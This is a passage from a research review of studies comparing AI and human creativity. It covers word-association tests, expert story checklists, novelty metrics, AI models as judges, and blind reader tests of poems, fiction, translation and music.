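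Larger models score higher, but the gains shrink as the models grow. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each tenfold increase in size went with a score about 1.5 points higher. The pattern was the same when the models wrote film synopses and a program scored how far apart the words were in meaning.

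The 26,585 people in that study averaged 80.9. People averaged 78.4 in Olson and colleagues' first sample and 77.0 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, an earlier comparison with GPT-4. Zhuo and colleagues scored all ten words instead of seven, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the human averages differ by almost four points, while *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) put the average model less than three points ahead of the average person. Whether models beat the average person can therefore depend on which people took the test.

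Results can also depend on the test. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) scored chains of free associations, in which each word is a response to the one before. The leading models matched a representative sample of American adults, and professional actors scored higher than both.

### Do the scores predict creative work?

The evidence that these tests predict creative achievement is modest even for people. The Divergent Association Task correlates with the Alternative Uses Task at between 0.32 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Schapiro and colleagues point out that the Alternative Uses Task correlates with people's reports of their creative achievements at only about 0.17 to 0.22. Even at 0.22, the test accounts for only about 5% of the variation in reported achievement.

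A program can also score well without doing anything we would call creative. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew random nouns from a dictionary database and scored them with newer embeddings, which are less affected by rare words. No family of models scored higher than the random nouns. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that picks words by their distance from one another, and it scored 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for models.

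People don't choose their words by drawing them from a dictionary, so the test might still work for them. Someone has to suppress the obvious associations to get from "bag" to "violin", and this may be a skill that helps with other creative work. But if a model has memorised a list of distant words, or has learned something like Schapiro's program, its score doesn't measure that skill. So the test has to be validated again on models.

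Schapiro and colleagues compared 55 models' scores on creativity tests with their results on benchmarks of creative work. The Divergent Association Task correlated with all three writing benchmarks, at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61. Because more capable models might do better at everything, the researchers removed the part of each writing score that MMLU-Pro, a general exam, could predict, and correlated the test with the remainder. The correlations were then 0.39, 0.53 and 0.68, all still significant. Those for the Remote Associates Test, which asks for the one word that goes with, say, "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", were no longer significant after this step, so that test seems to measure general ability.

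The adjusted figures can't go very high for some benchmarks. Scores on Arena, the first, correlate with the exam at 0.87, so the exam accounts for 0.87², or 76%, of their variation. Even a test that reproduced the Arena scores perfectly would correlate with the remaining variation at only √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49, so 0.39 is a good result.

However, the correlation was weakest in Arena, the only one of the three benchmarks where people voted on the writing. Language models graded the other two, so the correlation there may arise partly because models that name distant words also write prose that other models like. The test also failed to predict scientific ideas or how varied a model's answers are. It seems to reflect something about a model's writing, but it doesn't show that models are more creative than people.

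Nakajima and colleagues tried to fix the test by adding a cue. The model must name words that are far apart in meaning but all related to a cue such as "unity", for which Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "harmony". Small, cheap models generally scored higher on this version than advanced models, which stayed closer to the cue.

### Fourteen questions about a story

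A more direct approach is to test the stories. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they would judge a short story on Torrance's four qualities. They condensed their 126 suggestions into fourteen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story is free of clichés. Ten other experts, including literary agents and professors, then applied the questions to 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote twelve from one-sentence summaries of those plots. Three experts read each story.

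| Percentage of "yes" answers | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable world | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 |
| Earned ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 |
| Free of clichés | 91.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 2.8 |
| Several levels of meaning | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| Original form | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| All fourteen questions | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 |

The experts often disagreed on individual questions (their agreement was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more on how many questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69, so the total is more reliable than any single answer.

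The gap was enormous, but the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Editors at *The New Yorker* had chosen the human stories, while nobody chose the best of several attempts by each model. The models also had to keep expanding their stories until they were about as long as the originals, which probably hurt the pacing. The study included no stories by amateurs, so it could not show how the models compared with ordinary writers.

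Later evidence suggests that language models have caught up with amateur writers. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction with 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Human raters who didn't know the source of each story scored it from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, including Torrance's four. The models scored higher on elaboration (3.54 to 3.17) and authenticity. There was no significant difference on the other nine, including originality, where the models averaged 3.18 and the people 3.13. This doesn't show that the newer models would pass more of the fourteen questions, since Reddit stories are a much lower standard than *New Yorker* stories and the raters used a different scale.

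### Measuring novelty without readers

Expert readers are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for formulas to measure creativity. One common kind measures how much of a text also appears on the web. The Creativity Index, which Tutone and colleagues tested, calculates the share of a text's words that do not belong to any sequence of L or more words found in a huge collection of web text. It does this for each L from 5 to 12 and adds up the eight shares.

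If a 100-word passage contains one seven-word phrase from the web and is otherwise new, the share of words counted as new is 0.93 for L = 5, 6 and 7, and 1 for the five longer lengths. The index is then 3 × 0.93 + 5 = 7.79 out of 8. If the borrowed phrase were twenty words long, all eight shares would be 0.8 and the index would be 6.4.

The Creativity Index detects copied wording but not borrowed ideas. It would catch the program Ritchie worried about, which changed one word in each of ten sonnets. But if the program changed every fifth word, no run of five words would match and the poem would probably get full marks. Nonsense would get full marks too. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected 8,618 judgements by expert writers and found that unusual word sequences were somewhat more likely to be creative. However, the experts judged only about 9% of the most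 unusual quarter to be creative. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the index had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity.

The other common kind of measure uses embeddings, as the Divergent Association Task does, but compares whole sentences. A story scores high if its sentences are far apart in meaning. This misses coherence, since a story that wanders from subject to subject also scores high, and Tutone and colleagues found that higher scores went with slightly lower human ratings. They also tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts each next word, and found that readers slightly preferred the more predictable stories. Both results make sense if readers want occasional surprises in an otherwise coherent story.

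### Good singly, alike together

All these measures score one work at a time, and a model's hundredth story may be much less impressive to someone who has read the other ninety-nine. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers of very short stories get ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those stories as more creative, and the less creative writers gained the most, but the stories were also more alike.

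The models' own answers show a similar pattern. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's word lists, while people's most frequent word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the models Schapiro and colleagues tested, and 39 of its 40 lists contained "quasar". They also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. After tuning, the average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

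Comparing a single model with a single person is a fair way to judge ability, since a person might also repeat himself if he took the test forty times. But millions of people use the same few models, so the variety of what gets written depends on how the models compare with a population. Switching models may not add much variety. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found that answers from different models resembled each other much more than different people's answers did.

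The best-known claim of this kind is weaker. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models write 50 metaphors about time each, and reported that the metaphors formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models and found more than two clusters on all twelve topics. It also objects that the original study never measured how varied people's metaphors are, and people may well often compare time to a river too. Wenger and Kenett's result avoids this problem because they also tested people.

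### Models as judges

In 2023, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise a good story, which formulas can't do. They gave their fourteen questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and the models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'.

Tutone and colleagues' judge, a large open model, did little better in 2026. It gave all 100 machine-written stories a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and value, although it was not told which stories were machine-written. It gave the human stories lower marks on all eleven qualities. Even among the human stories, its rankings agreed only weakly with people's on creativity (0.23) and not at all on surprise (0.01). The researchers tested only one judge, so a better model might do better.

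The preference for machine prose also appears outside fiction. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had experts and a model compare drafts of literature reviews. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the model rated them 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on a scale like the one used for chess players. In chess, a gap that size would mean the weaker player wins about once in 280,000 games.

Model judges are better at some tasks. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that when people and a model labelled short stories by genre, tone, whether they followed the prompt and similar features, the model agreed with the people 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. Saakyan and colleagues found that a model's ratings of novelty matched expert writers' preferences better than counting word sequences did. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with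 Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between human raters and a model trained to score divergent-thinking tests. So a model can usually be trusted to identify a detective story or mark short answers to a familiar test, but not to judge whether a story is good.

People also disagree about what is creative, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three raters scored acronyms that participants made up with a model's help. The raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.23, and the model judge's scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.16. For images, the raters correlated with one another at 0.39, and the judge correlated with their average at 0.58. The judge's correlation can be higher than the raters' because averaging removes some of each person's quirks.

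Research proposals are a useful parallel because experts have to judge how promising an idea is before anyone has tried it. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about 72% of the time on which of two proposals was more original. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had labelled. The best model picked the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, guessing would score 50%, give or take about ten points, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

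## Blind judging of poems and stories

Neither formulas nor model judges can yet tell a good story from a bad one, so researchers still rely on human judges. To limit the effect of prejudice about machines, they use blind judging, in which people rate or choose between works without knowing who or what made them. The results look contradictory. General readers have rated ChatGPT's verse above T. S. Eliot's, while trained writers have rejected machine prose about three times in four. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked, whom they asked and what they gave them to read.

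### Rating, guessing and choosing

In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile described consensual assessment, the standard procedure for judging the creativity of human work. A researcher collects works that people made for the same task, such as short poems on one subject, and gives them to several judges with experience in the field. The judges work alone and see the works in different orders. The researcher does not define creativity for them or train them to agree. They rate the works against one another, not against the masterpieces of the genre. They also rate technical skill separately, so the researcher can check whether they are distinguishing it from creativity.

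Amabile counts a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. This avoids most of the arguments about novelty and intention, but the judges' average rating is a valid measure only if the judges agree. If any two judges' ratings correlate at r, the average of k judges' ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, three raters' ratings of acronyms correlated at only 0.23, so their average had a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum, would take eight such judges.

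In a guess-the-author test, readers say whether a person or a machine made each work. The test measures what readers know about machines as well as how good the machine is. A score of 50% could mean that the works are alike, or that they differ in ways these readers haven't learned to look for. A score well below 50% means that readers notice a difference but draw the wrong conclusion.

A preference test asks readers to pick the better of two works or to score each for quality. It shows what those readers like, which is close to what a publisher wants to know, but people can prefer a poem because it is familiar or easy.

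### ChatGPT and ten poets

The best-known experiment, reported in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), combines a guessing test with a preference test. Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten English-language poets: Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Dickinson, Eliot, Ginsberg, Plath and Dorothea Lasky. They excluded each poet's ten most popular poems on a poetry website and any poem of thirty lines or more. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept its first five poems for each.

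In the first experiment, 1,634 Americans each saw ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations of that poet, and said which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time. Since half the poems were real, this means they called the imitations human about 7 percentage points more often than the real poems. The five poems that readers least often judged human were all by human poets. More confident readers were slightly more likely to be wrong.

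Some press reports gave the number of participants as 16,340, which is the number of judgements (1,634 readers times ten poems). Ten answers from one person aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Readers did worse than chance either way, by almost nine standard errors if all 16,340 judgements were independent and by a little under three if each reader's ten answers counted as only one.

In the second experiment, a new group of 696 people rated ten of the poems, one for each poet, from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities. Five were by the poets themselves and five were by ChatGPT. Porter and Machery told a third of the readers that people had written all the poems, told another third that AI had generated them all, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them.

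The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher on overall quality, and every one of them beat every human poem. The largest gap was in rhythm, at 1.17 points. Originality was the one quality on which they had no significant lead. Readers who believed that AI had written the poems marked them 0.81 points lower than readers who believed that people had, so the label mattered, but slightly less than the poems themselves. (The next section deals with the effect of such labels more generally.)

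Five poems would all outrank five others by luck only once in 252 times, so these readers did prefer these five poems. But they compared ChatGPT's imitations of Plath, Whitman, Byron and others with real poems by different poets, including Eliot's satire on the readers of a defunct Boston newspaper. With only five poems on each side, some of the gap may come from which poets were imitated and which were represented by their own work.

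Porter and Machery think that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. When readers explained their guesses in the first experiment, they used phrases like "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Readers also expected to like human poetry more, so they took their enjoyment as a sign that a person had written the poem. This fits the finding that the tendency to call AI poems human disappeared once Porter and Machery took the quality ratings into account.

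### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read all the poems and was appalled. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he argues that almost nothing in the fifty AI poems is original or interesting, and that it is false to call them "indistinguishable."

One of the fifty ChatGPT poems is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Of the other 49, 42 consist of four-line stanzas, five are Shakespearean sonnets and two are single couplets, and nearly all keep a regular beat. Davis therefore proposes attributing a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule correctly sorts 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human poems, and five of the six human poems it mislabels are Shakespeare's sonnets. It also correctly classifies 85% of the 702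 poems in an anthology as human.

Davis devised the rule after seeing the AI poems, so it might do worse on new ones. But other evidence suggests that the habit is real. Walsh and colleagues also found in 2024 that GPT models' poems were uniformly rhymed, iambic and in four-line stanzas, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). In March 2025, researchers had a model continue Czech poems for *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), and it turned at least one free-verse poem into clichéd romantic rhyme. They deliberately used a minimal prompt to get the sort of verse likely to flood the internet.

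A reader who knew one fact about ChatGPT would have scored close to 90%, but the people in the experiment scored 46.6%. While 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, against 40% of the human ones, readers if anything tended to take rhyme as a sign of a human poet. Davis expects they would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind. The test therefore measured how little people knew about ChatGPT's verse in 2024, and that ignorance probably won't last.

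His complaint about the readers is harder to assess. About 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they saw. Porter and Machery reply in effect that experience made no difference, because the readers who knew more about poetry guessed no better. But only about 160 of the 1,634 read poetry more than a few times a year, and probably few of those were poets or editors, so we can't tell from the experiment how such people would have done.

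Davis also objects to the choice of poets, most of whom he thinks weren't writing for a mass audience. He expects that Kipling, Frost, Dorothy Parker or Edna St. Vincent Millay would do better with the same readers. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in Middle English, a severe handicap against an imitation in modern English. A preference for easy poems over hard ones can be explained without reference to machines. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. They praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cold about a sonnet by John Donne, to which one student could "find no other reaction except disgust".

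Davis accepts that preferring a cheery, shallow poem may be reasonable, but not that this makes it a better poem. He thinks the superiority of the real Whitman is "close to being an objective truth". He may well be right, but he reached that verdict knowing which poems were ChatGPT's. Consensual assessment is the obvious way to test it. A dozen poets could have rated the hundred poems blind, at little cost, to show whether experts share his view when they can't see the label. However, they would probably have recognized ChatGPT's poems by their four-line stanzas.

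### Picking the best poem

Porter and Machery used the first poems the model generated. In earlier studies, a person often chose which machine poems to use, and that choice could decide the result. In 2021 Köbis and Mossink tested poems by GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. In their first experiment, ordinary participants wrote the human poems. Judges preferred those poems 57% of the time but could identify the author only about half the time, according to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). Köbis and Mossink also compared machine poems that a person had picked as the best with machine poems drawn at random. Readers could tell the random poems from human work but not the hand-picked ones.

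A person who selects a program's best poems can make a weak program look like a strong one. If someone can reliably pick the best of n poems, that poem will on average be better than n/(n + 1) of everything the program writes, which is 91% for the best of ten and 99% for the best of a hundred. Porter and Machery cite a study of haiku with a similar pattern, in which readers rated AI haiku above human ones when a person had intervened, and equal to them when nobody had.

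By 2024 ChatGPT no longer needed this help to please casual readers of short poems. This doesn't settle whether a model needs help to please experts.

### Training a model on one writer

The most informative experiment so far used prose and showed the same texts to experts and general readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared three models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). Each task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of fifty admired authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Marilynne Robinson.

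A writer received twenty sample excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed summary of what the new excerpt should contain, based on a real passage by that author. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same prompt. This produced 150 pairs of human and machine excerpts.

The researchers then tried fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a narrow body of text. They bought the complete works of thirty of the living authors and cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised the events of each passage. For each author, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's own words, leaving out the passages used in the contest. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which competed against three human excerpts,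 making 90 pairs.

The judges were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They read each pair without knowing the source of either excerpt and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

The researchers report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Their figure of 1.87 for the experts' judgement of quality after fine-tuning compares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds of that are p/(1 − p), the odds of the opposite choice are (1 − p)/p, and dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))². So a ratio of 1.87 means that experts chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time. Converted in this way, the results are:

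| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, models with a prompt only | 27% | 57% |
| Style, models with a prompt only | 29% | 51% |
| Quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports stronger preferences among the same 28 experts, who preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases at first and the AI's in 62% after fine-tuning. Those percentages match 124 of the 150 pairs and 56 of the 90, so they probably count which excerpt won the vote of the three experts who judged each pair, a method that exaggerates a moderate preference.

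Before fine-tuning, then, experts and general readers judged the same prose differently. Experts also agreed with each other much more about quality, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.08 for general readers. The general readers' votes are still useful because each pair had nineteen of them and only three experts. The formula for panels gives a reliability of roughly 0.62 for the nineteen and 0.68 for the three, so each group has a collective taste. Those tastes differ. In their written reasons, general readers tended to mention flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and how fully a character's inner life came through. Amabile would have given readers no criteria, but these instructions asked them to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, which are strengths of machine prose, and that may have helped the AI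 a little.

The experts may have changed sides because clichés are bad writing and fine-tuning removed them. Or they may have recognised the habits of a chatbot in the prompted excerpts and voted against it, in which case the judging wasn't really blind. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, and the more confident it was, the less the experts liked the text. After fine-tuning it flagged only 3%, which must be one excerpt out of the thirty. Clichés explained about a sixth of the link between detection and dislike before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, though asking judges to guess the source after each choice would have helped. The estimates of machine text in Amazon's books that opened this report also relied on Pangram, so they would miss books by anyone who had fine-tuned a model in this way.

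The AI excerpt won more than half the quality votes for 28 of the thirty authors. How much an author had written made little difference. Two books were enough for Tony Tulathimutte, while Haruki Murakami had 22. Training and running a model cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel-length manuscript. However, the model's raw text would still need a lot of work to become a novel.

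But the contest was narrower than the title suggests. The human writers prepared by reading twenty excerpts from the author, while the fine-tuned model had trained on all of the author's work. The researchers didn't pick the best of many outputs, but they did rerun the model when it copied a phrase or left out part of the summary, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical errors. Most importantly, the real author had already decided what happens. One passage, by Annie Ernaux, is about the Sunday when her father tried to kill her mother, and its summary gives the events in order, from the lunch table to the cellar and back to the kitchen. Turning that into good prose is hard, but Ernaux had done the part that most people would call creative.

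This is strong evidence that a model can write a page of prose that trained writers prefer to their colleagues' attempts at the same exercise. The result upset many of the experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and found that several no longer trusted their own judgement of good writing.

### Stories without a set plot

General readers have since reacted in much the same way to machine fiction when the model also supplies the plot. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by ChatGPT and the rest by published fantasy authors. Lawrence (2025) reports that visitors did no better than chance at telling which stories were AI-written, and that the AI stories had the higher average score and the top place. One of the fantasy authors got four of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best. Lawrence says the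 test wasn't rigorous. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reflects how fans received the result.

The largest controlled experiment on stories is Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In its first part, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing. About 900 other people then read stories of both kinds and guessed whether a person or ChatGPT had written each one. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026).

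The Star's headline *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) is a little too strong. People who said they knew AI systems well did better at guessing, while people who claimed a literary background did no better, and by Il Foglio's account did worse. Davis's argument would predict this, since having read a lot of ChatGPT's writing helps people spot it and knowing Chaucer does not.

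Human and machine stories do differ in detectable ways. *StoryScope* (2026) gathered 10,272 writing prompts, each with a story by a person and stories by five models. It described every story by 304 features of its narrative choices, ignoring surface style, and programs trained on those features could still tell the human stories from the machine ones. Someone reading a single story has little chance of noticing such a pattern, because it only becomes visible over many stories. This is one reason to be cautious about studies in which each person reads one work, since they hide the sameness described in the previous section.

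Newer models have also been compared with more famous writers. SmarterX reports that in a *New York Times* quiz in March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared passages by Claude Opus 4.5 with passages by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin, Carl Sagan, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, and 54% preferred the AI's. With so many readers, the lead can't be luck, but the passages were only a few sentences long. The writer Ben Mauk objected that a book has to sustain a voice and develop its ideas over thousands of words.

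The test closest to Mauk's standard involves translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), fifteen avid readers read 8,000-word excerpts from Japanese, Polish and French novels, each in two English translations, one by a professional and one by a system of AI agents. They preferred the professional's version in 19 of 30 comparisons and correctly identified the AI's in 17. Thirty coin tosses would give 19 or more heads about one time in ten, so the preference count alone is weak evidence of a preference for the human translations. The AI also didn't have to invent anything, because it was translating existing novels.

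The table puts these studies beside two from the previous section.

| Study | Judges | Human works | Machine works and how the researchers chose them | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink (2021) | Ordinary participants | Poems, partly by amateurs | GPT-2; a person's pick or a random draw | Short poems | Readers spotted only the random ones; 57% preferred the amateurs' poems |
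| *Art or Artifice?* (2023) | Ten literary experts | *New Yorker* stories | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3; no picking | Whole short stories | Human stories passed 85% of the checks, the models' 9% to 30% |
| Porter and Machery | 1,634 and 696 non-experts | Ten famous poets | ChatGPT 3.5; first five poems | Under 30 lines | 46.6% correct; AI poems rated higher |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompt only | 28 writers; 516 general readers | Excerpts by the 28 writers | Three 2024 models; no picking | Up to 450 words | AI preferred by 27% of experts' votes and 57% of general readers' |
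| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | The same | The same | GPT-4o; reruns for copying or omissions, automatic clean-up | Up to 450 words | AI preferred by 58% and 70% |
| Lawrence | Blog visitors | Published fantasy authors | ChatGPT | About 350 words | Guesses at chance; AI rated higher |
| *Bot or not* | 1,682 and about 900 adults | Three stories | Three ChatGPT stories | Short stories | 39% and 52% correct; AI rated higher |
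| *New York Times* quiz (2026) | 86,000 readers | Five famous authors | Claude Opus 4.5 | A few sentences | 54% preferred the AI |
| Tutone and colleagues | Human raters | 100 amateur stories from Reddit | 100 by five models | Short stories | Level on nine qualities of eleven; AI ahead on two |
| *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* | 15 avid readers | Professional translations | AI agents' translations | 8,000 words | Human version preferred in 19 of 30 |

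### Judges, opponents and length

In almost every study since 2024, general readers rated machine writing as equal to or better than human writing. Experts have disagreed, but only two of the studies here tested them, and both used models that are now at least two years old. The 27% figure for prompted models applies to models from 2024, and a current model might do better without fine-tuning. Someone should repeat the prompted-model half of the experiment before citing it as a limit on machines.

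The human side of the comparison varies just as much. MFA students imitating somebody else's style for $75 fall somewhere between the Reddit amateurs and the *New Yorker* authors, and the exercise may not show them at their best. Whether a model "beats human writers" can depend on which of these groups represents human writers. The choice becomes arbitrary when a study uses only a few works. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) had twenty people compare two stories by ChatGPT-4o with one by Alberto Moravia, so it couldn't separate their view of human writing from their view of that Moravia story.

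Selecting the best outputs has the opposite effect and makes the machine look better, but the gain depends on how much the model's work varies. If every poem it writes is competent and much the same, the best of a hundred will be only slightly better than the first. This may be why selection mattered so much for GPT-2 and seems to matter less now, though none of the recent studies tested this directly.

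The biggest gap in this research is length. Nobody seems to have had expert judges compare complete novels blind, and no study varied the length while keeping the model and the judges fixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their short excerpts by arguing that a page isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain over a whole book. They are right about voice, but a page can't show whether a plot holds together or an ending feels earned.

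Reading time is the main obstacle to blind judging of novels. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 to compare ten pairs of excerpts, at most 9,000 words in total. At that rate, paying one expert to read a 100,000-word novel would cost about $830, and having ten experts read ten human and ten machine novels would cost about $167,000. Most literature departments could not afford that, but it is a small sum for an AI company. The organisers of a 2024 competition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, have already tried a workable method with short stories. They accepted entries by people, by AI and by both together, had each entrant document in a separate file how the work was made, and showed the judges only the work (Park 2026, in *Creative Writing and AI*).

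## Blind judging of music, images and ideas, and the effect of the AI label

A song takes three minutes to judge and a picture takes a few seconds, so researchers have run much larger blind tests of music and images than of fiction. Blind tests of research ideas are slower and smaller, but someone can carry out the ideas afterwards and find out whether the judges were right.

### Three rock tracks and 9,000 listeners

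The best-known figure about AI music comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for the streaming service Deezer in October 2025. Ipsos asked 9,000 adults in eight countries to listen to three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and say whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of participants failed, and summarized this as 97% of people being unable to tell the difference.

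The summary overstates the result. Passing probably meant getting all three tracks right. In that case, someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time, and someone who knew that exactly one track was human but guessed which one would fail 67% of the time. Deezer gave neither baseline. Only 3% of listeners passed, fewer than would be expected from coin tosses, which suggests that many of them made the same mistake about at least one track.

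The choice of tracks may explain why. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Listeners may have mistaken the old recording for AI, or the AI tracks may have sounded like ordinary modern rock. The percentage is very precise because there were 9,000 listeners, but it is based on only three recordings. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it has applied for patents on its method of detecting AI music.

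### Musicians and other listeners

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They took AI songs that users of the song generator Suno had posted on Reddit, rather than generating their own. The human songs came from independent artists on the website Jamendo, in a 2019 collection that predates the sale of such generators. Each listener heard two random pairs of songs and two pairs that a program had matched for similarity, with one AI song in every pair. The researchers analysed only the answers of the 308 people who recognised the opening of Beethoven's Fifth in a final check and knew none of the other songs.

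When listeners tried to pick out the AI's song from a pair, they were right 53% of the time on random pairs, about what they would get by guessing (50%). They were right 66% of the time when the two songs were similar, and 75% when the similar songs had lyrics. This is probably because two songs in the same style differ in fewer ways, so a strange voice or an odd mix stands out.

These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. Those answers were all wrong, so listeners identified the AI song in only 34% of all answers.

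Other things being equal, the odds of a right answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten years as for people who had played for less than one. Knowing about AI music multiplied the odds by about 2.4, and twenty extra years of age roughly halved them. Formal musical education did not help. Listeners who explained their choices by the vocals, the sound or the production were right more often. Most of the songs are now at least two years old, though, and newer generators may no longer produce the faults that listeners noticed.

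Two other experiments with musicians found less skill, but both used narrower material. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, tested 71 musically trained listeners on 18 short melodies. A composer wrote some of them, a small program trained on that composer's songs generated others, and the rest were program output that the composer had revised. Listeners wrongly attributed 54.7% of the human melodies, which is slightly better than the 67% error rate expected from guessing among three possible answers. On the AI and revised melodies they were close to guessing. The melodies had no vocals or production, which were the useful clues in the test with Suno songs.

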